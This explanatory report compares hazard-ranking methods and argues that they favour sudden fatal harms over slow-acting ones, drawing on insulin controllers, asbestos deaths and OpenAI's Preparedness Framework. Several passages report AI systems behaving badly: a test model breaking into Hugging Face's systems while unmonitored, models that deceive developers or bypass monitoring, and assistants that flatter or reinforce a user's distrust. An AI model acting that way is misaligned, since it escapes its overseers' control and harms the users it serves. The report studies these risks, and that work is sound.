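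| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Groups affected | 20 |
| Losses | 145 |
| Hazards before merging | 1,159 |
| Hazards after merging similar ones | 50 |
| Hazards for which the researchers designed safeguards | 3 |

Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. But somebody has to judge the results, and spending one minute on each of the 1,159 hazards would take more than 19 hours. The language model can also merge similar hazards, as it did here under human supervision, but a careless merge could hide an important hazard.

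One merged hazard was that the app recommends trails "in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions". Hong and colleagues say they would not have anticipated it without the analysis. It combines immediate dangers, such as a storm that can kill a hiker the same afternoon, with the damage that thousands of visits may do to a fragile habitat over several years. The two need separate requirements because a weather check would help protect hikers from storms but would not protect the habitat.

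The three hazards that the researchers took further were poor personalisation, the lack of a dashboard for monitoring the app, and the lack of a way for users to withdraw consent. They were illustrating the method, so leaving out the storm doesn't mean they considered it unimportant. But a long list of hazards won't protect anyone by itself. A developer with time for only three hazards out of 50 still has to choose, and could easily choose the most familiar or the easiest to fix.

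### Do language models think of slow-acting harms?

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents Constitutional Meta-STPA, a tool in which language models write most of an STPA. Ordinary software controls the structure. For every command in the system, it creates a blank for each of the four ways the command can be unsafe. The model must fill in each blank or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't accidentally skip one.

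The researchers also gave the models 21 rules for good analysis, such as not inventing safety standards and putting a measurable condition in every constraint. To test the rules, they wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis and ran each three times under five sets of instructions, for a total of 300 responses. With the rules, the average safety score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. So specific rules can change what a model writes, although the researchers also wrote the scoring criteria. None of the 21 rules requires the model to look for harms that take months or years to appear.

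They ran the tool on a patient-controlled infusion pump, among other machines, and published the full lists of losses from four models. Such pumps commonly deliver painkillers, but the device is similar to the insulin controller and carries a similar danger of overdose. The lists contain 41 losses in total.

| Model | Losses | Unsafe control actions, average of three runs | Closest entry to a slow-acting harm |
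|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 207 | Adverse health outcome from incorrect dosing |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 120 | Staff exposure to hazardous medication |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9 | 99 | Loss of patients' trust after repeated false alarms |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 64 | Patient harm from the wrong drug, concentration or rate |

None of the 41 entries explicitly describes a health harm that builds up over months or years, though "adverse health outcome" and exposure to a hazardous drug could each include one. For example, no model listed gradual dependence, an obvious candidate if the pump delivered an opioid. All four models listed death, regulatory non-compliance, and loss of or damage to data. Three listed financial loss, and three listed damage to someone's reputation.

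These lists could be defended on the grounds that a patient may use such a pump for only a few days after an operation, when long-term harm is less of a concern. But the list from Claude Sonnet 4 includes injuries in home care, where treatment can last much longer. The four models are well behind the best of 2026, and a newer one might do better. Tetteh and colleagues used the newer Claude Opus 4.8, but to analyse AI tools, including their own, rather than the pump.

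The longer analyses probably don't make up for the omission. Claude Sonnet 4 produced more than three times as many unsafe control actions as Llama, but each one still has to lead to a loss on the list. If nobody has listed opioid dependence as a loss, the analysis has nowhere to record a dose that slowly causes it.

For the same reason, an analysis can fill in every blank and still miss a whole kind of harm. When Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the researchers' own tool, it filled all 156 blanks, and every unsafe action had a linked hazard and a constraint. Tetteh and colleagues point out that their software guarantees most of this. The model also never marked a blank as not applicable, which is a little suspicious because some combinations usually make no sense when people do an STPA by hand. A model that has to fill a blank may invent a problem for it.

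The tool can give the models a starter list of common losses for a field such as medicine. Adding "harm from months or years of slightly wrong doses" to the medical list would be a simple improvement, because the models could then refer to that loss in every later step.

### Do separate analysts agree?

If two competent teams analyse the same product and list different hazards, each team has probably missed something. The overlap between their lists is therefore a useful check on any method of hazard analysis, even when nobody knows all the hazards.

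The PHASE study can't compare different analysts' results because one person led every analysis. The researchers acknowledge that an analyst's values and assumptions affect the result, and they recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds do the work and compare their lists. Tetteh and colleagues also lack a human comparison, and they describe scoring by practising safety engineers as the most important validation still to be done.

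They did measure agreement between language models, and their experience shows how much the result depends on the method of comparison. Their first version compared the labels that the models had given to each item. It reported 100% disagreement, because the models used different names for the same things. The next version compared words. If *A* and *B* are the sets of words in two items, leaving out common words such as "the", then

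similarity = (number of words in both *A* and *B*) / (number of words in either).

The tool counts two items as a match if the similarity is above 0.4. Take "The patient receives an overdose" and "The medication given to the patient exceeds the safe dose". They describe much the same event, but the only significant word they share is "patient", out of eight, so their similarity is 0.125 and the tool would treat them as different. The researchers therefore also compared the items with a second model that represents the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers. The table gives the share of items that matched when GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both analysed the researchers' tool:

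| Item | Match by shared words | Match by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 25.7% | 86.8% |
| Hazards | 19.6% | 70.7% |
| Controllers | 75.3% | 78.7% |
| Unsafe control actions | 22.2% | 75.2% |
| Constraints | 15.7% | 58.4% |

Tetteh and colleagues treat the higher figures as an upper bound, so the real overlap in hazards could be from about 20% to 71%, which is too wide a range to say whether the two models' results agree well. Both models come from OpenAI, so their results may agree more than those of models from different companies would. By either measure, the results agreed least on constraints. Two analysts can recognise the same hazard and still disagree about what the system must do to prevent it, which directly affects the requirements.

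High agreement would not prove that the lists were right. The four infusion pump lists overlapped heavily, and all four left out slow-acting harms. Five pump engineers who had learned about hazards from failure reports might also agree almost perfectly, yet miss harms that a kidney specialist might notice immediately. For a second opinion, someone with different experience is probably more useful than another engineer or another run of the same model.

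### Which harms should count as hazards?

Part of the problem is that people disagree about what the lists should contain. Safety engineering developed around machines that can kill people, damage property or pollute the environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the field increasingly counts some psychological harms as well, and that its widening scope has caused considerable debate.

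*From Silos to Systems*, by Dobbe and his co-authors, argues for a broad scope. It defines a loss as the loss of anything that stakeholders value, so its lists include privacy, creativity and diversity. It holds that safety depends on how people, software and institutions interact, and so can't be established by examining the model alone. It also points out that almost everyone agrees a crashing aeroplane is unsafe, whereas people often disagree about the harms of AI. It therefore makes listing the losses the first step. An analyst can still leave out a social harm, but others can see the omission and object to it.

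Hong and colleagues extend the list to polarisation and loss of skills. These harms would mostly develop slowly, so an analyst who considered only deaths and injuries would probably miss them.

The main objection to a broad scope is that "hazard" can lose its precision. In the hiking app example, a lack of personalisation is listed as a loss, and the lack of a central dashboard as a hazard. But a dull recommendation does not harm the user, and a dashboard is a safeguard, so its absence matters only if there is something dangerous to monitor. If items like these are in the same list as the storm, a reviewer has to read them all to find the one that could kill someone.

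This is a good reason to list commercial disappointments separately, but not to leave out psychological harm. A person whose delusions get worse has suffered an injury, even if it isn't physical. Describing the hazard precisely is harder. "The chatbot is bad for users' mental health" is too vague for anyone to recognise when it has happened. A more useful description is "The chatbot has repeatedly agreed with a user who believes that their family is poisoning them", because two people reading the conversations could probably agree on whether it had happened.

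Social harms such as polarisation are more difficult because no single conversation contains the harm, and people with different politics may disagree about whether it is a harm. The developers could still record polarisation in the hazard log, but they would need an agreed measure of it before they could write a testable requirement.

### Hazards in safety cases for frontier AI

The dispute has practical consequences for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe, like the assurance cases that the FDA began to recommend for insulin pumps. It can cover only the hazards that someone has identified, so if the initial list is narrow, the safety case will be too.

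Feakins and colleagues use the same broad definition of a hazard as ISO. They call an event that can cause harm a hazardous event, which they think roughly corresponds to what AI researchers call a threat model. They mainly criticize the research literature on frontier safety cases, which developers have drawn on. That literature concentrates on catastrophes, such as a model that deceives its developers or helps someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. One influential framework, by Clymer and colleagues, sets the threshold for a catastrophe at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Buhl and colleagues use a broader scope.

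Feakins and colleagues find this inconsistent. Their example is goal misspecification, in which developers train a model towards a goal that differs from what they want. Researchers already recognise this as a hazard, but does it become a hazardous event only when it causes billions of dollars in damage, or when someone could foresee a certain number of deaths? Does the model also have to be superintelligent and scheming, and who decides? Developers can use a threshold to choose which hazards to deal with first, but the model has the same fault on either side of it.

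The threshold also excludes less dramatic harms. Feakins and colleagues mention sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. Sycophancy could reinforce people's biases or cause psychological harm, but some definitions leave it out so that the analysis can focus on catastrophes.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise the timing of the work. Much of the literature is about whether a finished model shows dangerous behaviour before release. By contrast, an aircraft engine is safe because its designers made careful decisions throughout development, and tests such as firing birds at it are only one part of the evidence. Frontier developers already publish test results and system cards, which describe a model's risks and safeguards. Feakins and colleagues think these are a good basis for keeping hazard logs, but note that the field still lacks the established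 standards from which other industries derive many of their safety requirements.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raises a different objection. He argues that writing safety cases harms developers' reasoning, and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence, from the start of development. But they accept the underlying worry. Safety engineers have long complained of "paper safety", where a team writes the document to confirm a decision it has already made.

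Their worked example is also about catastrophes. Its top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and the example covers only weapons capabilities and deceptive models. In a separate illustration, one safeguard against a model helping with weapons is to train it on people's ratings of its answers, but this can make it more sycophantic. They suggest that whoever is responsible for the risk may then choose to accept the extra sycophancy. The safeguard would reduce an immediate hazard but increase a slow-acting one, much as an insulin controller that guards against low glucose can leave its user's glucose too high.

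## How do ranking methods put immediate fatal hazards first?

A team that has found 50 hazards but has time for only a dozen needs a way to choose. Most teams score the hazards or look them up in a table, which is quicker than arguing about each one and leaves a record an auditor can check. The rules differ between industries, but nearly all combine severity with some measure of likelihood, and none of the common ones includes latency.

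### The risk priority number

In the scored version of FMEA, the team gives each failure mode three scores, usually from 1 to 10. Severity (*S*) is how bad the effect is, with 10 typically meaning death. Occurrence (*O*) is how often the failure happens. Detection (*D*) is how easily the failure slips past the existing checks, so a 10 means that nobody would notice it in time. The risk priority number, or RPN, is the product:

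RPN = *S* × *O* × *D*

It can be anything from 1 to 1,000, and the team works down the list from the highest.

Dassa (2026), in *Standards and Safety*, gives an example from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Engineers there scored the failures of a vessel that keeps accelerator parts cold with liquid helium. They scored each factor from 1 to 4 and required extra safety measures if the product of the scores (the RPN) exceeded 8 or if any single score was 4. Loss of the vessel's insulating vacuum got a severity of 3 and a 1 for each of the other two factors, so its RPN was 3 and the engineers added no measures. A ruptured bellows got a severity of 4 and two 1s. Its RPN of 4 was well below the limit, but the engineers had to act because of the severity score. They sized a safety valve for this failure, which lowered its severity to 2.

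Dassa acknowledges that the scores are partly a matter of opinion, and an RPN from one analysis can't be compared with an RPN from another. Even within his table, the loss of vacuum gets a 3 with asphyxiation and cold burns among its listed effects, while the ruptured bellows gets a 4 with neither listed. He doesn't explain the difference.

Multiplying the scores is also a problem because it treats them as real quantities. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 2, but nobody has shown that it is five times worse. A failure that scores 10 × 2 × 4 and one that scores 2 × 8 × 5 both come to 80, although the first could be a rare death and the second a frequent nuisance.

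The formula has no term for time. Time can enter through the occurrence scale, for example if the team defines the scores as failures per year, but that only counts failures. It doesn't measure how long the user lives with the effects.

### One episode or ten years

The insulin controller shows how much depends on this. The scores below are illustrative, and a real team would have to justify each one.

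| Entry | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden overdose | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 |
| Slight underdosing, judged one episode at a time | 2 | 8 | 3 | 48 |
| Slight underdosing, judged over ten years | 8 | 8 | 3 | 192 |

The overdose can kill, but it is rare and the dose limit catches some of the bad commands. One afternoon of slight underdosing is common, nearly harmless and visible on the sensor. If the team counts the harm from underdosing over ten years instead of one afternoon, the long-term damage raises its severity to 8 and moves it from the bottom of the list to the top, even though the controller is the same.

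With the other two scores fixed, the RPN for underdosing is 24 times its severity. It exceeds the RPN for the overdose once the severity reaches 4 (an RPN of 96). A team could therefore rank mild underdosing first without believing that it is nearly as bad as death.

The comparison slightly understates the overdose risk, though, because only the underdosing is now scored over ten years. A user is more likely to have at least one overdose in ten years than in one year. If the team raised the overdose's occurrence score from 2 to 4, its RPN would be 160, still below the underdosing's 192. With an occurrence score of 5, its RPN would be 200 and the overdose would rank first again.

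The detection score for underdosing may also be too low. A sensor easily shows one afternoon of high readings, but somebody has to check the averages to notice ten years of them. If nobody does, a detection score of 8 would be more realistic, and the RPN would be 512. A team can therefore get almost any ranking it likes from scoring choices that are each easy to defend. It should at least write down the period that each score covers and use the same period in every row.

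People usually score a single episode, because they naturally imagine a failure happening once. For a chatbot, an episode is typically one answer or one conversation. An answer that helps someone make a poison would get a very high severity score. An answer that flatters a lonely user would get a 1 or a 2, even if the user receives a similar one every night for a year.

### Severity-by-probability tables

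Many industries leave out detection and use a grid of severity against probability. ISO 14971 lets medical device manufacturers draw up their own. The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), includes a grid that many others have copied. It has four severity categories (catastrophic, critical, marginal and negligible) and five levels of probability from frequent to improbable, plus a sixth for hazards that the designers have eliminated. Each cell is rated High, Serious, Medium or Low.

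The overdose would be catastrophic but remote, which the grid rates as Serious. One episode of underdosing would be negligible but frequent, which is Medium. Ten years of underdosing could cause permanent partial disability, which counts as critical, and a critical, frequent hazard is High. The RPN gives the same order.

This standard defines probability over the life of an item, and its severity categories include occupational illness as well as injury, so its definitions give an analyst good reason to consider years of use. But the grid doesn't add small harms together. A thousand negligible episodes are still a frequent negligible hazard, which can't be rated higher than Medium. A catastrophic hazard is rated at least Medium unless the designers eliminate it, so a fatal failure that will probably never happen gets the same rating as a trivial one that happens every day.

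### The classes for cars in ISO 26262

Car makers use ISO 26262 for hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction. *Engineering Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2024) describes its first steps. A team lists hazards, combines each one with relevant driving scenarios, and calls each combination a hazardous event. It then assesses the risk of each event and writes a safety goal for each one that affects safety.

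The assessment uses three classes:

| Factor | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0: no injuries | S3: life-threatening or fatal injuries |
| Exposure to the driving situation | E0: so unlikely that the team can ignore it | E4: high probability |
| Controllability by the driver or others | C0: generally controllable | C3: difficult or impossible to control |

Severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C) together determine the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D. The level sets how strict the development and testing must be. ISO 26262 lists the combinations in a table, but if none of the classes is 0, adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower requires only ordinary quality management. Steering that locks at motorway speed would probably get S3, E4 and C3, and therefore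 D. The same fault at walking pace in a car park might get S1, E4 and C1, a total of 6.

Engineers can judge exposure by the share of driving time that a car spends in the situation, with more than 10% giving E4. This measures the time in which an accident could happen and doesn't capture damage that builds up. ISO 26262 also uses a "fault tolerant time interval", the shortest time in which a fault could lead to a hazardous event if no safeguard acts. For a steering fault, that can be a fraction of a second.

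None of the three classes covers how likely the malfunction itself is. The ASIL is meant to make engineers keep the malfunction unlikely, so a fault's rarity doesn't lower its level. This strongly favours immediate fatal hazards. Insulin controllers aren't rated with car classes, but if they were, an overdose during sleep would get S3, E4 because people sleep every night, and C3 because a sleeping user can't respond, so its level would be D. A single episode of slight underdosing would be S0 and get no ASIL. Ten years of slight underdosing might be S2, E4 and C3, which gives C, still below the overdose.

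A car's own slow-acting hazards would be hard to get onto the list at all. Nouri and colleagues, who were building a language-model tool for this analysis, write that impact speed in a possible collision is an essential factor in assessing the risk. The guidance in ISO 26262 also illustrates severity with the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors developed for crash injuries. Years of driving with a badly adjusted seat can hurt someone's back, but that injury involves no impact speed to estimate.

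Schemes for other machines use similar factors. *From Silos to Systems* and the other worked examples of STPA mostly avoid scoring, but *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* presents a tool that helps engineers rate severity, exposure, probability of occurrence and avoidability, and derives a safety integrity level from these ratings. The ratings include likelihood again but still omit latency.

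### Rules that start with severity

An RPN can rank a possible death below a nuisance, and engineers have tried to prevent that in several ways. The simplest is to sort by severity and use the other scores only to break ties. With the illustrative scores, the overdose comes first with 10, ten years of underdosing second with 8, and one episode last with 2. The overdose would stay first even if it became a hundred times rarer. Time can affect the ranking only by changing the severity score, so a hazard that takes years can overtake one scored 10 only if it also scores 10.

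The *FMEA Handbook* (2019), published jointly by the US and German car industry groups AIAG and VDA, replaces the RPN with an "action priority" of High, Medium or Low. The team looks up severity first, then occurrence, then detection. The method doesn't strictly sort hazards by severity, though people often describe it as putting severity first. With scores of 10, 2 and 4, the overdose gets Low because it is rare and the existing checks are fairly good, while ten years of underdosing, with 8, 8 and 3, gets High. The comparison is rough because the handbook defines its own scales, but a team that adopted it to keep fatal hazards at the top could find one rated Low.

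Here are the results side by side:

| Rule | Sudden overdose | Underdosing, one episode | Underdosing, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk priority number | 80 | 48 | 192 |
| MIL-STD-882E grid | Serious | Medium | High |
| ISO 26262 classes | D | None | C |
| Strict sort by severity | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| AIAG and VDA action priority | Low | Low | High |

If the team judges underdosing per episode, the overdose ranks first under four of the rules and ties under the fifth, but if the team judges it over ten years, the overdose ranks first under only two. In this example, the choice of unit affects whether the immediate hazard comes first more than the choice of formula does. Teams often argue about formulas but may never discuss the unit, because the form they fill in has no box for it.

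The CERN rule would catch the slow-acting hazard without anyone calculating the cumulative harm, because it requires action if *any* score, including occurrence, reaches the maximum. On its scales from 1 to 4, one episode of underdosing might get 1 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 2 for detection. The product is 8, which doesn't exceed the limit, but the 4 for occurrence would still require action. The rule would also catch every harmless event that happens often enough to score 4, so the team would have more rows to deal with.

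### Accident deaths and disease deaths in Britain

Officials count both kinds of harm in workplace safety. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 2026), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, reports that 126 workers died in work-related accidents in the year to March 2026, including 31 killed by falls from a height. The total is provisional, but it is the lowest on record outside the pandemic years.

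A count of fatal accidents at work does not include deaths from disease. HSE estimates that past exposures at work lead to about 11,000 deaths from lung disease each year, or 87 for every worker who dies in an accident. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease accounts for 35% of them. Asbestos causes both mesothelioma and lung cancer, which account for 20% each.

HSE can count accident deaths individually, so that figure is more reliable than the one for lung disease, which HSE's *Health and safety at work* (2025) bases partly on epidemiological estimates. Mesothelioma is easier to count than other lung diseases because it appears on death certificates. HSE reports 2,146 mesothelioma deaths in 2024, 17 times the number of accident deaths.

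Many of the people who die of mesothelioma today breathed in the asbestos before the 1980s, so their deaths are a poor measure of how dangerous British workplaces are now. It is fairer to compare them with deaths from accidents around the time of exposure. Accidents killed 495 workers in 1981, but mesothelioma alone now kills more than four times that many people a year.

Annual accident deaths fell by about three quarters between 1981 and 2026. Some of the fall is probably due to the decline of heavy industry. But *HSE Latest Annual Work-related Fatalities* (2026), from the asbestos training association UKATA, describes a steep increase in mesothelioma deaths over the last 50 years, although the number has now started to fall. A factory inspector in the 1980s who judged progress by accident deaths would have seen steady improvement even though thousands of workers already had asbestos fibres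 in their lungs.

The official cost estimates have a similar gap. Ingham (2026), in *Workplace injuries and ill health cost Great Britain £24.6bn a year*, reports these figures from HSE:

| | Injuries | Ill health |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in 2024/25 | £6.9 billion | £17.6 billion |
| Working days lost in 2025/26 | 4.6 million | 35.0 million |

Ill health costs much more, even though HSE's cost model leaves out illnesses with a long latency, such as cancer. Leaving them out is reasonable for measuring what this year's workplaces cost, but anyone who used the totals to decide which harms to prevent would give those illnesses no weight.

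### Why sudden deaths get attention anyway

A team could choose the right unit, rank underdosing highest, and still deal with the overdose first because of other pressures. The evidence for these pressures varies in quality.

People can usually trace a sudden harm to its cause. After an overdose, the pump's log records the dose and the time. Slow-acting harms seldom leave such clear evidence. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma after several employers exposed them to asbestos. The Court of Appeal rejected the claims because nobody could show whose asbestos had caused the cancer. The House of Lords reversed the decision, holding that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. The judges had to relax the ordinary test of causation even for a disease that nearly always comes from asbestos. Kidney disease has many causes,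 including diabetes itself, so an insulin user who developed it would find it much harder to blame the controller.

Reporting duties also tend to start with an event. Device manufacturers must report a death or serious injury to FDA within 30 days of learning that their device may have contributed to it. Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives providers of high-risk AI systems at most 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone has died. The definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to health, which could build up slowly. But the duty to report depends on a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and usually nobody can establish either for slow-acting harm.

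HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) breaks down accident deaths by industry, kind of accident, age, employment status and region, so an employer can see which accidents to prevent this year. Nobody could produce the same breakdown of deaths from this year's asbestos exposures, because those deaths haven't happened yet. British employers must report some diseases, but only after a diagnosis, and by then the worker may have retired.

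Even for injuries, employers' reports cover only a small part of the total. According to Ingham, employers reported 58,298 non-fatal injuries in 2025/26, compared with 688,000 that workers described in a survey. Much of the gap is legitimate because employers have to report only the more serious injuries.

Legal liability is another reason to look at sudden deaths first. Nisbet (2026), in *Safer, Not Necessarily Safe*, points out that most fatal accidents at work involve well-understood risks, which makes prosecution much more likely. According to Mondaq's *HSE Fatality Statistics 2025/26*, a comment by the law firm Gateley, HSE vigorously prosecutes employers over falls from height and often obtains huge fines. Both sources are law firms that advise employers, so they have some interest in making the threat sound serious, and neither compares accidents with disease. On the other side, Bridges,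 in *HSE steps up scrutiny of workplace health risks*, thinks HSE's annual report is a sign that it is becoming less tolerant of poor occupational health services. *Fairchild* also shows that employers can have to pay for slow-acting harms, though they may pay decades later, when the managers who made the decisions have left.

Finally, people misjudge how common different kinds of death are. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to estimate how many Americans died from each of 41 causes. Participants judged that accidents killed about as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. They overestimated deaths from tornadoes and homicide and underestimated deaths from stroke, asthma and diabetes.

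Slovic's later work suggests that suddenness is only part of the explanation. *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes how people rate hazards on many characteristics, most of which reduce to two dimensions. "Dread" covers hazards that feel uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and "unknown" risk covers hazards that are new, hard to observe or delayed in their effects. The more dread a hazard caused, the more people wanted it strictly regulated. Nuclear power scored high on both dimensions, although many of the deaths people feared from it would be cancers years after an accident. So a delayed harm can frighten people a great deal, but slightly high glucose doesn't because it is familiar and undramatic.

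Slovic also found that experts' ratings of risk followed expected deaths per year much more closely than the public's did. This is somewhat reassuring, since engineers fill in the severity scores. But experts can only follow estimates that someone has made, and a team that scores underdosing by the harm it does in a single afternoon will estimate no deaths from it.

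## Is it right to put immediate, severe harms first?

People notice sudden deaths more than slow ones, and the usual scoring methods often rank sudden deaths higher too. Putting them first could still be right, because an unbiased team might think it through and decide to prevent the overdose before the kidney disease.

### The case for the priority

The simplest argument for putting immediate, severe harms first is that a fatal overdose can't be corrected afterward. A user whose glucose has averaged 190 mg/dL for a year can still get a better dose tomorrow and may avoid most of the damage.

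How quickly a harm occurs matters even when it isn't fatal. If an injury follows within hours, the developer's last good chance to prevent it is before release. If the harm develops slowly, the developer has later chances, because users visit clinics, researchers publish studies and the next version can correct the fault. Treatment may also improve in the meantime. So it makes sense to spend the weeks before release on hazards that nobody can fix afterwards.

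Tests for immediate hazards also give clearer results. An engineer who cuts the sensor signal after a meal dose knows within the hour whether the controller returned to the basal rate. Finding out whether the controller causes kidney disease takes years, and the engineer must then separate the controller's effect from that of diabetes itself. A month of work on overdoses that reliably removes some risk saves more people than a month on kidney disease that produces an inconclusive study.

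Another argument for putting the largest disasters first is that they could remove the means of dealing with everything else. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) argues that a model that can carry out cyberattacks, act for long periods and bypass the company's monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and reduce all other risks. For example, a developer that has lost control of a model can't correct its tendency to flatter users.

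An incident in 2026 supports this argument. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time because it had underestimated what the model could do. If developers still lack basic controls on immediate dangers, they have a good reason to build those controls first.

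### OpenAI's five criteria

The Preparedness Framework is an unusually explicit statement of such a rule. OpenAI uses it to decide which dangerous capabilities to measure before it releases a model, and what safeguards the model then needs. Under version 2, from April 2025, OpenAI gives a capability this treatment only if the risk meets all five of these criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires |
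|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm |
| Measurable | Tests of the model can closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | The harm could reach the threshold for severe harm |
| Net new | Nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Once the outcome occurs, people feel the harm immediately, or no feasible remedy can prevent it |

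OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It set the threshold this high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Its other safety work covers many lesser harms. Its economic threshold is about a hundred times higher than the one in the safety case framework by Clymer and colleagues.

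Three capabilities currently meet the criteria, and OpenAI calls them Tracked Categories:

- **Biological and chemical:** helping people to create or use biological or chemical weapons.
- **Cybersecurity:** helping to find and exploit security flaws, or carrying out attacks.
- **AI self-improvement:** speeding up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable.

Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological threat, and Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to reach Critical, in cybersecurity.

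The criteria also exclude some dangers that are both immediate and severe, because a risk must be testable too. Nuclear capabilities, for example, are not a Tracked Category. OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It therefore lists nuclear capabilities among its Research Categories, which cover capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the five criteria.

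### What "instantaneous or irremediable" covers

A slow harm can meet the fifth criterion, because the criterion joins its conditions with "or." Mesothelioma, for example, takes decades to appear but is incurable, and an AI risk with the same pattern would meet it too.

OpenAI relies on the second half of the criterion. It tracks self-improvement partly because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities is "potentially irremediable". A model can show that it has reached the Critical level in this category by making AI progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. OpenAI is therefore willing, at least here, to use a measure that takes months to observe.

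The fifth criterion excludes harm that is slow and treatable, and the second excludes harm that is slow and permanent but hard to measure. Together, they exclude a good share of the slow-acting hazards in this report.

The result also depends on what counts as the outcome. OpenAI wrote the criteria for frontier AI, not insulin pumps, but the controller illustrates the problem. Suppose a fault leaves thousands of users with high average glucose. If the outcome is "users average 210 mg/dL", a larger dose can correct it, so the hazard fails the fifth criterion. If the outcome is "users have advanced kidney disease", the damage is mostly permanent, so the hazard passes. The same hazard therefore passes only when the team describes it at a stage where prevention has already failed.

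OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in version 2, but this may not have been because the harm is slow. OpenAI says only that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", without naming the criterion, which could have been severity or novelty rather than speed. It adds that many of these risks need society-wide solutions. According to Fortune (2025), the company planned to deal with them through its terms of service, limits on political use, and monitoring of how people use the models after release.

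It is harder to see why persuasion is not a Research Category, since OpenAI created that list partly for capabilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously.

### The planned rewrite and the legal version

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin reports that the company is doing so because most of the document dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the existing framework to classify Astra. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November 2026 include an updated Model Spec (the company's published rules for how models should behave) but no new framework, so the April 2025 criteria are probably still in force.

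The rewrite may not change much for slow harms, because a break-in and a model with dangerous hacking skills prompted it. OpenAI's new monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20% to the computing cost. That time scale suits a cyberattack, but it seems poorly suited to detecting that a user is becoming slightly more isolated each month.

OpenAI also has a separate document for its legal duties in California and the EU, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The two differ in ways that affect slow harms:

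| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Timing | Immediate or irremediable | The deaths or damage come from "a single incident" |
| Manipulation | Outside the framework | Included, but the approach is "exploratory" |

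The legal document sets a much lower threshold, but its numerical example covers only harm from a single incident. If a product contributed to 5,000 deaths over ten years, one at a time, the total would be large enough for the Preparedness Framework but would not match this example. Other harms could also qualify, since the definition only "includes" the example, but it gives readers no other number to use.

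The legal document covers harmful manipulation, but its examples are influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns, so a chatbot that flatters a lonely user would not clearly fit. OpenAI has set no risk tiers for manipulation and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

At least one other company in the industry takes an approach similar to OpenAI's. According to a footnote in the Preparedness Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly informed the five criteria.

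### Trajectory neglect

The best recent argument against putting immediate, severe harms first is in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026). The paper calls a risk "accumulative" if it develops through the repetition, order, persistence or feedback of people's interactions with AI. It calls it "trajectory neglect" when people underestimate such harms because safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents.

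The main example is a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who read the replies one by one could approve them all. Over many sessions, though, the assistant may keep confirming the same story and learn which explanations the user likes, until the user finds it hard to consider any other.

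Li and colleagues give three reasons why people overlook this sort of harm:

- **Salience.** A pandemic is easy to imagine, and a dangerous answer is easy to copy and show to someone. A gradual loss of confidence leaves nothing comparable to look at.
- **Attribution.** If a user becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may have contributed, or the user may have turned to it because they were already isolated.
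- **Measurement.** Testers can score an answer against a fixed rule. To study a change in a person, they have to choose an outcome, a starting point and a period, and an average can hide a small group who got worse.

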